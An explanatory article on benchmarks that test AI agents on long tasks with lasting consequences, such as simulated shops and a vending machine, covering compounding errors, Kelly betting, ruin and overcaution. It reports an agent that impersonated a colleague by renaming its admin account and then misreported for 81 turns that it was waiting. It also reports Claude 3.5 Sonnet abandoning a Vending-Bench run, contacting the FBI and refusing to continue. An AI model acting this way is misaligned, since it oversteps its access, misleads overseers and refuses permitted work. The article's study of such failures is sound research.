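# Testing AI agents on long tasks with lasting consequences: ruin, excessive caution and overtrading

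## How a test with lasting consequences differs from a set of separate questions

Most tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have been sets of questions with known answers. An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system, and receives the results of its earlier actions. Since 2025 researchers have built tests that give an agent money, stock or a simulated company and let it act for hundreds or thousands of steps. The agent's earlier actions then limit what it can do later, and some agents that answer questions very well run a business badly.

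An agent works in a loop of observing its situation, choosing an action and seeing the result. Software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory and passes each result back to the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents a run, meaning one complete pass through a task, as the chain x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on. Each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each a is an action, and each o is what the agent observes of the result.

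In a set of separate questions, the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next, so an evaluator can score each answer alone, shuffle the order and take an average. In a test with lasting consequences, the situation at each step depends on the model's previous action and everything before it.

Many agent tests fall between the two. An agent that fixes one reported software bug works in a loop, but *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes such tasks as having clear goals, short durations and quick feedback. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that mistakes in these short tests rarely compound.

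### Four properties of a small shop

One test with lasting consequences is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a small online shop using data from a Chinese shopping platform. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible.

The shop's cash, stock, unshipped orders and reputation carry over from one day to the next, which makes them persistent state. If the agent leaves an order unshipped for more than two days, the platform cancels it and the shop's reputation falls. Reputation multiplies demand, so before limits on market capacity apply, a shop with the worst reputation gets 15% of the demand it would get with the best. The same product at the same price can therefore sell well in one run and badly in another because the agent forgot to ship orders weeks earlier. The agent's memory is also part of the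 state. As the transcript grows, the harness deletes the oldest parts, and the agent keeps only what it has saved from them in a store of at most 20 notes.

Some of the agent's actions are also hard or impossible to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows, which the harness can always roll back by cutting the transcript, and what the agent has changed in the world, which it can roll back only in part. It calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or the compensation costs too much. Checking the shop's bank balance uses ten minutes of the simulated working day but changes nothing else outside the agent. Buying stock is harder to undo, because the shop pays for an order in full as soon as the negotiation ends, and an agent that later closes the shop can liquidate the leftover goods for only 10% of what they cost. Restoring an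 earlier copy of the agent would not bring the money back, and it could make things worse because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

Feedback comes late. An order of 40 mid-priced accessories costs the shop 2,447 yuan on the day the agent places it and brings in its first cash on day 16, because the goods have to arrive, sell and ship, and the platform then holds the revenue for nine days. If customers send goods back, they do so days after the sale. Meanwhile, the agent has to keep buying and setting prices without knowing whether the order was a good one. Other simulations have much longer delays. In FM-Bench, where an agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years, the benefits of spending on young players come years later.

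Finally, the run can end early, because the shop goes bankrupt after ten days in a row with a negative bank balance. Suppose the agent has 2,800 yuan, the shop costs 100 yuan a day to run, and no other money is coming in. The agent places the 40-unit order and has 353 yuan left. The balance turns negative on day 4 and the run ends on day 13, three days before the first cash from the order would have arrived. The shop goes bankrupt even though every unit might have sold at a profit.

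Designers choose how harsh the end state is. In CEO-Bench, a simulated software startup, the run stops as soon as cash falls below zero. FM-Bench lets a fired or insolvent manager return a limited number of times but deducts points for it.

### Why an average over steps stops describing performance

Suppose two agents each run the shop. The first makes five mistakes in 500 steps, all of them small, such as setting a price slightly too low. The second makes a single mistake at step 100, when it spends nearly all its cash on stock that will not sell in time, and the shop soon goes bankrupt. Both agents were right in about 99% of the steps they took, but that average leaves out the hundreds of steps the second agent never reached.

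A real record of an agent's work shows the same imbalance. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two, the renaming and the misdirected message, decided the result.

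People often estimate an agent's chance of completing a run by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, then all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, the chance of success is just under one half for a run of 69 steps and about 0.7% for a run of 500.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability s:

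H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, a step reliability of 99% allows a task of 69 steps, and 99.9% allows about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would be barely noticeable on a question set, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. At 99.9%, the 500-step run succeeds 61% of the time.

The formula shows how sensitive long runs are to small error rates, but it is a poor forecast, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

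It is too pessimistic wherever an agent can notice and repair its errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about six in ten have not failed, even though it makes new errors at the same rate. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a shopkeeper who checks the stock every morning can make many mistakes and stay in business. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the idea to an extreme by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as they arise.

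An estimate that treats errors as independent is too optimistic when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse a model did at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering were already largely unaffected in September 2025, so this weakness may matter less for current agents than it did for agents then.

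Agents working with tools show a similar but uneven pattern. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. The multiplication rule predicts that it would complete 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. Three stronger models in the same test still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks.

There is also evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, which is the multiplication rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord gave up the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the failure rate declined for every model in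 Hamilton's analysis. The difference is large at the extremes. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies that it succeeds about 0.1% of the time on ten-hour tasks, while Hamilton's typical curve implies about 6%.

This need not contradict Sinha and colleagues, because they made one task longer, whereas Hamilton pooled many different tasks. A pool mixes tasks an agent can do easily with tasks it cannot do at all, and that alone would make the failure rate appear to decline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied only on the rest, so no single p describes that agent.

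Some errors in the shop are far more dangerous than others, which the multiplication rule ignores. A misread product description costs a few yuan, but a misread bank balance can bankrupt the business. An agent could get far more than 99% of its steps right and still fail most of its runs if its rare errors fall on the large orders. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It reports, largely on evidence from a simulated vending business, that runs instead either go well or derail completely, with no reliable way yet to predict which. Fan and colleagues' results partly fit that description. Four of their eighteen models went bankrupt in some runs but not in others, although the demand model and the suppliers' pricing rules were the same every time. Evaluators therefore have to score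 whole runs, and more than one per model.

### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Researchers call all of this "long-horizon" testing, but they do not agree on what the horizon is. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) says that definitions vary between benchmarks. Counting steps does not settle the question, because an agent that keeps failing and retrying can take eighty operations to do a job that needs only twenty. Here, "horizon" means the number of steps, or the simulated time, over which an agent's decisions are scored together.

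The more important difference is whether the task has an endpoint. Fan and colleagues borrow a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward. An *episodic* task ends when the agent reaches a set goal, such as repairing a fault in a program. In a *continuing* task, the agent keeps a business or a portfolio going with no goal that would end the task, and the evaluator scores what has accumulated.

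METR's "time horizons" belong to the episodic kind. They give the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually one half. The steps of a task must depend on one another, so METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's older set of tasks became unreliable for anything above 16 hours, and METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

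An agent with a week-long time horizon cannot necessarily look after a shop for a week. When repairing software, an agent can usually try a fix, run the tests, discard the fix and try again without making the final program worse. An agent running a shop pays for every attempt, and its work is never finished, so it can always lose what it has earned.

A continuing test has to stop at some point. E-Commerce Bench stops after 365 days and CEO-Bench after 500. The evaluator chooses the end date, which can affect how an agent should play. As the last season approached in FM-Bench, the higher-scoring models cut back on slow-paying investments. That is sensible in a test with a known end, but it would damage a club that carried on.

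### Ruin, excessive caution and overtrading

Three failures recur in continuing tests. Ruin means losing so much that the agent can no longer act or recover. Excessive caution means passing up actions that would raise the score when the risk of ruin is too small to justify doing so. Overtrading means trading so often that the costs exceed what the trades can earn on average.

A test made of separate questions cannot show ruin, excessive caution or overtrading. A model cannot be ruined by question 40, because it still gets question 41, which is worth as much as before. Some question sets deduct marks for wrong answers and let the model abstain, which reveals a kind of reluctance. But whether a shopkeeper is too cautious depends on how a loss today would affect the rest of the year, and a wrong answer to a separate question does not affect the questions after it. The model also has no opportunity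 to overtrade by acting too often, because the examiner decides how many questions there are.

A separate question about risk can show whether a model knows the formula for the Kelly stake, the share of its money to bet for the fastest long-run growth. But testing whether the model still bets that share after ten losses in a row requires a task in which it actually loses ten times in a row and then has to bet again.

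## The mathematics of growth, stake size and ruin

Suppose an agent can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A winning bet earns the amount staked, and a losing bet loses it. The agent knows the coin's bias, so it only has to choose how much of its bankroll, the money it has available to stake, to put on heads each time. If it always stakes a fifth of its bankroll, it typically ends with about 420 times what it started with. If it always stakes half, it typically loses more than 99.99% of its money, even though every bet had a positive expected return.

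### The stake that grows fastest

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and asked how fast the gambler's money could grow. Suppose the gambler stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll on every bet, wins with probability p, and earns a profit of b for each unit staked on a winning bet. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting bankroll V₀ has become

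V = V₀ (1 + bf)ᵂ (1 − f)ᴸ

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Over many bets the share of wins settles close to p, so the logarithm of the bankroll grows at an average rate per bet of

G(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

To find the fraction that makes G as large as possible, set its slope to zero:

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f gives

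f* = (bp − (1 − p)) / b

This is the Kelly stake, in the form used in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006). The curve G bends downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak. For the coin, b is 1, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20% of the bankroll.

The numerator of the formula is the edge, the expected profit per unit staked. If the edge is zero or negative, the best stake is zero, and fees can push a small edge below zero. The denominator reduces the stake for long shots. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) gives an example in which every bet has an edge of 14%. The Kelly stake is 14% of the bankroll at even odds but only 2.8% at odds of five to one, because a bettor who usually loses has to survive longer losing streaks.

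The table applies these formulas to the coin. "Typical" means the result of a run with 180 heads and 120 tails, which is also the median run. Both money columns show multiples of the starting bankroll.

| Stake per toss | Typical final bankroll | Mean final bankroll | Chance of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91 | 380 | 0.4% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 420 | 129,000 | 4% |
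| 40% | 0.48 | 11 billion | 52% |
| 50% | 0.00004 | 2.6 trillion | 87% |

Growth rises until the stake reaches 20%, then falls, reaching zero at a stake of about 39%. Thorp shows that if a bettor keeps staking more than this critical fraction, the bankroll will almost surely shrink towards zero. When the edge is small, the critical fraction is roughly twice the Kelly stake. With a 53% coin, for instance, the Kelly stake is 6% and growth falls to zero at a stake just under 12%.

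### How the mean can explode while most runs fail

At a stake of 50%, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.5 and a loss halves it. One win and one loss together multiply it by 0.75, so the bettor loses a quarter of the bankroll despite winning half the bets. In a typical run of 180 wins and 120 losses, the losses and 120 of the wins together reduce the bankroll to about a quadrillionth of its original size. The other 60 wins multiply what is left by 37 billion, which is far too little to recover the loss.

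The mean bankroll, by contrast, grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 per toss, which compounds to a factor of 2.6 trillion over 300 tosses. More than half of that mean comes from runs with at least 245 heads, and fewer than one run in a quadrillion has that many. An evaluator who repeated the test a million times would almost certainly never see such a run. The average over those million runs would be far below the true mean and would depend mostly on the luckiest few.

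Kelly noted that staking everything on every bet, the extreme case, maximises the gambler's expected capital, but that this would be "little comfort" because the gambler would probably be broke after many bets. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson gives an example of 20 bets, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. A gambler who stakes everything each time multiplies their expected fortune by 315 but has a 99.97% chance of losing it all.

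### Ruin with fixed stakes

Many people bet a fixed sum instead of a fraction. They can then reach exactly zero, and the classical gambler's ruin formula gives the chance that they do. Suppose a gambler stakes one unit each time at even odds. Let r be the chance of ever being one unit down. Either the gambler loses the first bet, with probability 1 − p, or wins it and must then fall by two units, which has probability r². So

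r = (1 − p) + p r²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. When p is above one half the smaller one applies. A gambler with n units has to fall by one unit n times over, so the probability of eventual ruin is

((1 − p) / p)ⁿ

For the 60% coin, the chance of eventually going broke is two thirds to the power n, where n is the number of betting units the gambler starts with. A gambler with $25 who bets $5 at a time has five units and a 13% chance of going broke. Betting $1 at a time raises n to 25 and cuts the chance to about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. If the chance of winning each bet is one half or less, anyone who plays forever is certain to go broke.

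Smaller stakes always make ruin less likely, but they also earn less, so Thorp calls this "timid" betting unattractive. Three hundred bets of $1 earn $60 on average. Staking 20% of the bankroll each time instead typically turns $25 into about $10,500, because the stakes grow with the winnings.

### How a Kelly bettor can still go broke

A bettor who stakes a fifth of the bankroll keeps four fifths after a loss, so the bankroll would never reach zero if stakes could be arbitrarily small. But real bets have a minimum size. If the minimum is one cent, a Kelly bettor with less than five cents can no longer stake 20%. Ziemba reasons that a careful bettor would round stakes down and stop betting with one unit left. That bettor has avoided bankruptcy but can't act any more, which counts as ruin in a test of agents. Falling that far from $25 would take about 29 losses in a row, or a longer bad spell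 that includes some wins. Thorp considers the danger negligible as long as the smallest stake is tiny compared with the starting bankroll.

Borrowing is more dangerous, because a borrower can lose more than the whole bankroll. Thorp applies the Kelly formula to Berkshire Hathaway shares, using estimates of their past growth and volatility, and gets a holding of 6.2 times the investor's own money. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can adjust the holding continuously. But the American stock market fell by 23% on one day in October 1987, and a fall of that size would cost an investor with this holding about 1.4 times their own money. Thorp advises against borrowing anything like that much.

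Ruin most often comes from a wrong estimate of p. Suppose the coin lands heads 55% of the time but the agent believes 60%. The right stake is now 10% of the bankroll, but the agent stakes 20%, which is about where growth stops. After 300 tosses it typically has 0.96 times its starting bankroll. If the coin is fair, the same 20% stake typically leaves the agent with 0.2% of what it had.

### Fractional Kelly

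The usual defence is to stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter. For a coin that the agent believes has a 60% chance of winning, half Kelly means staking 10% of the bankroll. If the true chance is 55%, half Kelly typically multiplies the bankroll by 4.5 over 300 bets and quarter Kelly by 3.1, while full Kelly loses a little. If the agent is right about the coin, half Kelly typically multiplies the bankroll by 91, while full Kelly multiplies it by 420. Half Kelly's growth rate is only a quarter lower, but the difference compounds over the 300 bets.

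Staking too much reduces growth much more than staking too little. Staking half the right amount keeps about three quarters of the growth, whereas staking double the right amount loses all of it. A bettor who is unsure of the edge should therefore lean towards the smaller stake, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Thorp argues that estimates are more often too high. A system that looks good on past data may partly reflect chance patterns in that data, and a system that does work attracts other people's money, which reduces the edge.

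In 1994, Thorp tested a sports-betting system with a $50,000 bankroll and Kelly stakes based on deliberately low estimates of the edge. It made $123,000 over 101 days, against an expected $89,000. Because the estimates were low, Thorp thinks luck explains at most part of the difference. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a football betting test for AI agents, reports that the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter used fractional Kelly to guard against estimation errors. According to *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021), the full Kelly stake is provably best only under conditions that are impossible to meet, and modified versions of it are common among bettors.

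Fractional Kelly also reduces swings in the bankroll when the estimate is exactly right. By Thorp's approximation, a gambler who stakes c times the Kelly stake indefinitely has a probability of x to the power (2/c − 1) of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll. The chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll is therefore one half at full Kelly and one eighth at half Kelly. Half Kelly lowers the growth rate by a quarter, and in Thorp's experience most people gladly accept that in exchange for the smaller swings.

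### The score decides how much risk is right

The Kelly stake maximises the average logarithm of wealth. An evaluator who scores agents by another measure rewards a different stake, even with the same coin and the same 300 tosses.

If the score is the average final balance, the best policy is to stake everything on every toss. The mean is then about 6 × 10²³ times the starting bankroll, but all of it comes from the single sequence of 300 heads, and every other run ends with nothing. An evaluator who gave each model five or ten runs would see only zeros and would rank the agent with the best policy last.

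If the score is average log wealth, a 20% stake is best. KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues, uses this kind of score. Its reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. A run that reaches exactly zero has a log wealth of minus infinity, so no success in other runs can make up for it.

An evaluator who scores agents only on survival rewards betting as little as the rules allow, or nothing. An agent that bet nothing for 300 tosses would get full marks, the same as one that survived and made a fortune.

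Rank in a contest is the most complicated case, because the right stake depends on the rivals and on the number of bets. Thorp points out that over a single bet, a bettor who stakes more than Kelly finishes ahead of a Kelly bettor whenever the bet wins, which for the coin is 60% of the time. Over two tosses, a bettor who stakes less than Kelly finishes ahead 64% of the time, because the Kelly bettor leads only after two heads. With many rivals, a larger stake again improves the chance of finishing first. Suppose 99 agents each toss their own coin 300 times and stake 20% on each toss. A hundredth agent that also stakes 20% has a 1% chance of finishing first. If it stakes 40%, it will probably lose money, but its chance of finishing first rises to about 1.7%.

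A prize for reaching a target can justify even more extreme behaviour. In Thorp's example, a player must multiply the bankroll by 1,024 in ten even-money bets, which is possible only by staking everything each time and winning all ten.

Kelly's stake can still be the best choice in some contests. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, studied two investors who compete over relative wealth and who may each first swap their starting capital for a fair gamble with the same mean. They proved that both should then invest to maximise expected log wealth, for any scoring rule that never penalises a player for being further ahead. The proof requires both players to face the same random events. Ferguson gives a counterexample in which they bet on separate games, each with a three-quarters chance of winning. A player who stakes everything then beats an opponent who follows the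 Bell and Cover strategy nine times in sixteen. Models on a leaderboard are in the same position if each model's runs have their own randomness, so an agent may be able to improve its chance of coming top by taking risks that lower its growth.

An agent that stakes 5% on the coin is therefore far too cautious if the score is average log wealth, since it typically ends with 14 times its starting money when the best stake would typically give 420 times. If only survival counts, the same agent is taking a needless risk. Whether an agent is too cautious depends on the objective, so the evaluator has to state it. An instruction to finish with as much money as possible, like the one in the simulated shop, does not state it fully. It could mean the highest mean result, for which the best stake on the coin is 100%, or the highest typical result, for which the best stake is 20%.

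### The dispute over log utility

Economists have argued for decades about whether average log wealth deserves special status among these objectives. They usually describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that the person maximises its expected value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether from $10 to $20 or from $1 million to $2 million.

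The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this is only one taste among many. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarises the argument: no single strategy can maximise every utility function at once. The coin shows how much this matters. One standard family of utility functions has a parameter β for aversion to risk, where a β of zero means caring only about the mean and a β of 1 gives the logarithm. For the 60% coin, the best stake f satisfies

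(1 + f) / (1 − f) = 1.5^(1/β)

Someone with a β of 0.5 should stake 38%, someone with a β of 2 should stake 10%, and someone with a β of 4 should stake 5%. All three judge the coin's odds correctly, and their percentages stay the same however many tosses are left. The person who stakes 38% will typically end with only about 1.4 times the starting money, but accepts that for a small chance of a huge win.

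Defenders of the Kelly stake reply that it wins in the long run whatever one's tastes. Thorp sets out the main theorem, which Leo Breiman proved in general form in 1961. With probability one, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of anyone using an essentially different strategy grows without limit as the number of bets increases. The Kelly bettor also reaches a distant target in the shortest expected time. Kelly had already denied that the logarithm had anything to do with the value a gambler places on money. It appears because changes in log wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* likewise treats the expected logarithm as the growth rate one person experiences over time, rather than an average over many imagined people who each bet once.

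Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, concedes that the log maximiser will beat him with odds that approach certainty, but says that his own strategy serves "my own tastes for risk". He had argued in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, that being virtually certain to end ahead does not make a strategy optimal for any finite number of bets. The probability of ending ahead does not measure how far ahead or behind the bettor is in the remaining cases.

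Ziemba defends Kelly investing in practice but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, and illustrates one of them with a simulation. An investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. Across 1,000 runs with full Kelly stakes, the median final balance was $17,269. The investor made more than 100 times the starting money in 166 runs but made no profit in 130, and the worst run ended with $18. With half Kelly stakes, the median fell to $8,043, but only 46 runs made no profit and the worst ended with $145.

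The Kelly bettor's advantage can also take a very long time to show. Thorp considers a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1% or 3% on the same tosses. With the 60% coin, where the edge is much larger, the Kelly bettor has about an 80% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10% or 30% after just 300 tosses. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the log strategy can take a great many plays to outperform in risky ventures, but only a moderate number when risk is low.

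The two sides disagree less about mathematics than about what the bettor wants. The forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* makes roughly this point, saying that the Kelly stake appeals either to people whose utility is close to logarithmic or to people who want the best typical outcome. A person may want neither, but a test designer has to choose an objective, and the growth argument is a good reason to choose log wealth when agents reinvest their earnings over a long horizon. The argument doesn't hold when they can't reinvest. Kelly's own example is a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever bet has the highest expected return.

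### People betting on a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave this game to 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms. Each received $25 and had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 tosses, to bet any amount on either side of a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Participants kept their final balance, up to a $250 cap that the researchers revealed only when someone placed a bet that could reach it.

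Only 21% of them reached the maximum, which the researchers defined as ending with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, ending with less than $2. The remaining 51% finished with $75 on average, and the average payout overall was $91. In the researchers' simulations, steadily staking between 10% and 20% gave a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. The chance fell to about 70% at a stake of 5%, which is often too slow, and at 40%, which is too volatile.

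Those simulations assume 300 tosses, but the participants averaged only 119, partly because the game ended for anyone who went bust or reached the cap. The smaller number of tosses does not excuse their poor results, because a steady stake of 20% typically produces about eleven times the starting money after 119 tosses, which is enough to reach the cap.

The participants' average stake was 15% of the bankroll, which is close to ideal for this game. They failed because their stakes varied erratically. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single toss at some point, and some doubled their bets after losses because they believed this was the best strategy. An evaluator who looked only at the average stake would have missed the problem. Five participants had heard of the Kelly formula, but two of them still did poorly. One barely doubled the $25, and the other had only broken even after about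 100 tosses.

Some of the large bets may have been reasonable. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, points out that the $25 was not all the money the participants had. Someone with savings outside the game can stake a large share of the game money, or even all of it, while risking very little of their total wealth. But no attitude to risk can justify betting on tails, which pays the same as heads and wins less often. Two thirds of the participants bet on tails at least once, and 29 of the 61 did so more than five times. Those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

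The cap also means that 20% isn't exactly the right stake. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an online analysis, solves the capped game for a player who wants the highest average payout, by working backwards from the last toss. With one toss left and $25 in hand, staking everything gives an expected $30 and the Kelly stake only $26, and there is no later toss to save money for. With three tosses left, the best first stake is still the whole $25. With 100 left it is $4, and with 150 left it is $3, because a player with plenty of time can approach the cap slowly and gains nothing by overshooting it. Over the full 300 tosses, perfect play earns $246.61 on average, so the participants earned about 37% of that.

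In some settings, people can adapt their appetite for risk to the way wealth grows, even though many of Haghani and Dewey's participants failed to keep their stakes steady for half an hour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which gambles either multiplied participants' wealth or added fixed sums to it. Participants behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when the gambles were multiplicative, and became close to indifferent to risk when the gambles were additive. In each case, this is the attitude that makes wealth grow fastest.

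## How such a test is built: a simulated vending machine run for a year

An agent running a business has many things to decide, often waits days for the results, and can lose track of its situation in the meantime, whereas a player in the coin game has only one thing to decide and sees the result at once. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a very simple business, a single vending machine. Ordering drinks, stocking them and setting prices are each easy, so when an agent that can do all three still fails, the likely cause is the length of the run.

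Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In November 2025 the company released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, whose leaderboard listed 63 models by September 2026.

### Inside the simulation

In the original version, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. If it cannot pay for ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

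To get stock, the agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. The wholesalers are real companies, but a language model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using web search results about each company. An order has to include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive in the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent receives an email about the delivery.

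The agent runs the machine by giving instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot and can move goods from storage into the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The first agent therefore has to ask the second to find out what is in the machine.

Once a day, a formula calculates how many of each product customers buy. GPT-4o sets three hidden numbers for every product: a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2, sales of six a day and an elasticity of −1.5. Charging $2.40, which is 20% more, cuts sales by 30%, to 4.2 cans a day. The formula then adjusts the figure for the weekday, month and weather, so a sunny weekend in June brings in more than a rainy Monday in February. A good variety of products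 increases sales, but offering too many cuts them by up to half. Finally, the formula adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of cans in the machine.

The agent sees only the sales and has to work out the rest from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did some of this in its best run. It kept track of average daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human who took the same test did not.

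Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5, 25 or 75 minutes or by five hours, depending on the tool, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages, however many days had gone by, so an agent that did more each day had fewer days to earn money.

At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the record. To keep anything older, the agent has to save it with one of three memory tools, none of which has a size limit: a scratchpad for notes, a store that files each text under a label, and a database that can be searched by meaning.

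### The results of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs and scored it by net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods. The table shows results for some of the models and one human.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
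| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Its net worth rose in only three of its five runs. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, and the models used tools much less after about 120 days.

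The human comparison is limited because it comes from one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand and got through 67 simulated days in five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted nearly twice as long on average, which gave it more time to earn money, but it also earned more per day. Backlund and Petersson expect that other people's results would vary much less than the models' did, partly because the player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played.

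Backlund and Petersson found that the settings also affected how GPT-4o mini performed. When the agent started with $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items, because it had less time to place an order before the fees used up its money. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales; the agent then tended to get stuck, waiting day after day and doing nothing to sell more.

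### How a run collapsed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run began with an ordinary mistake. The agent had ordered goods and, on the morning of their expected delivery date, told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods had not arrived yet, so the second agent reported an error.

The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email, but it concluded that the system had failed. It also misunderstood the bankruptcy rule and thought the run would end after ten days without sales. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an executive team about the "imminent" failure of the business, and then announced that it was closing down.

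The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. The agent mistook the next $2 charge for theft and wrote to the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". The harness kept sending an automatic message to carry on. The agent kept refusing, replying that the business no longer existed and that this was now a police matter, until its last replies were empty.

By its own count, the agent had lost $24 in fees and had $476 left. That matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score in the table, so the run almost certainly ended with 95% of the starting money unspent. The agent could have gone on trading at any moment, so this was not ruin. It scored higher than the average for several models that did sell things, because it spent nothing on stock and the run ended after only about 18 simulated days.

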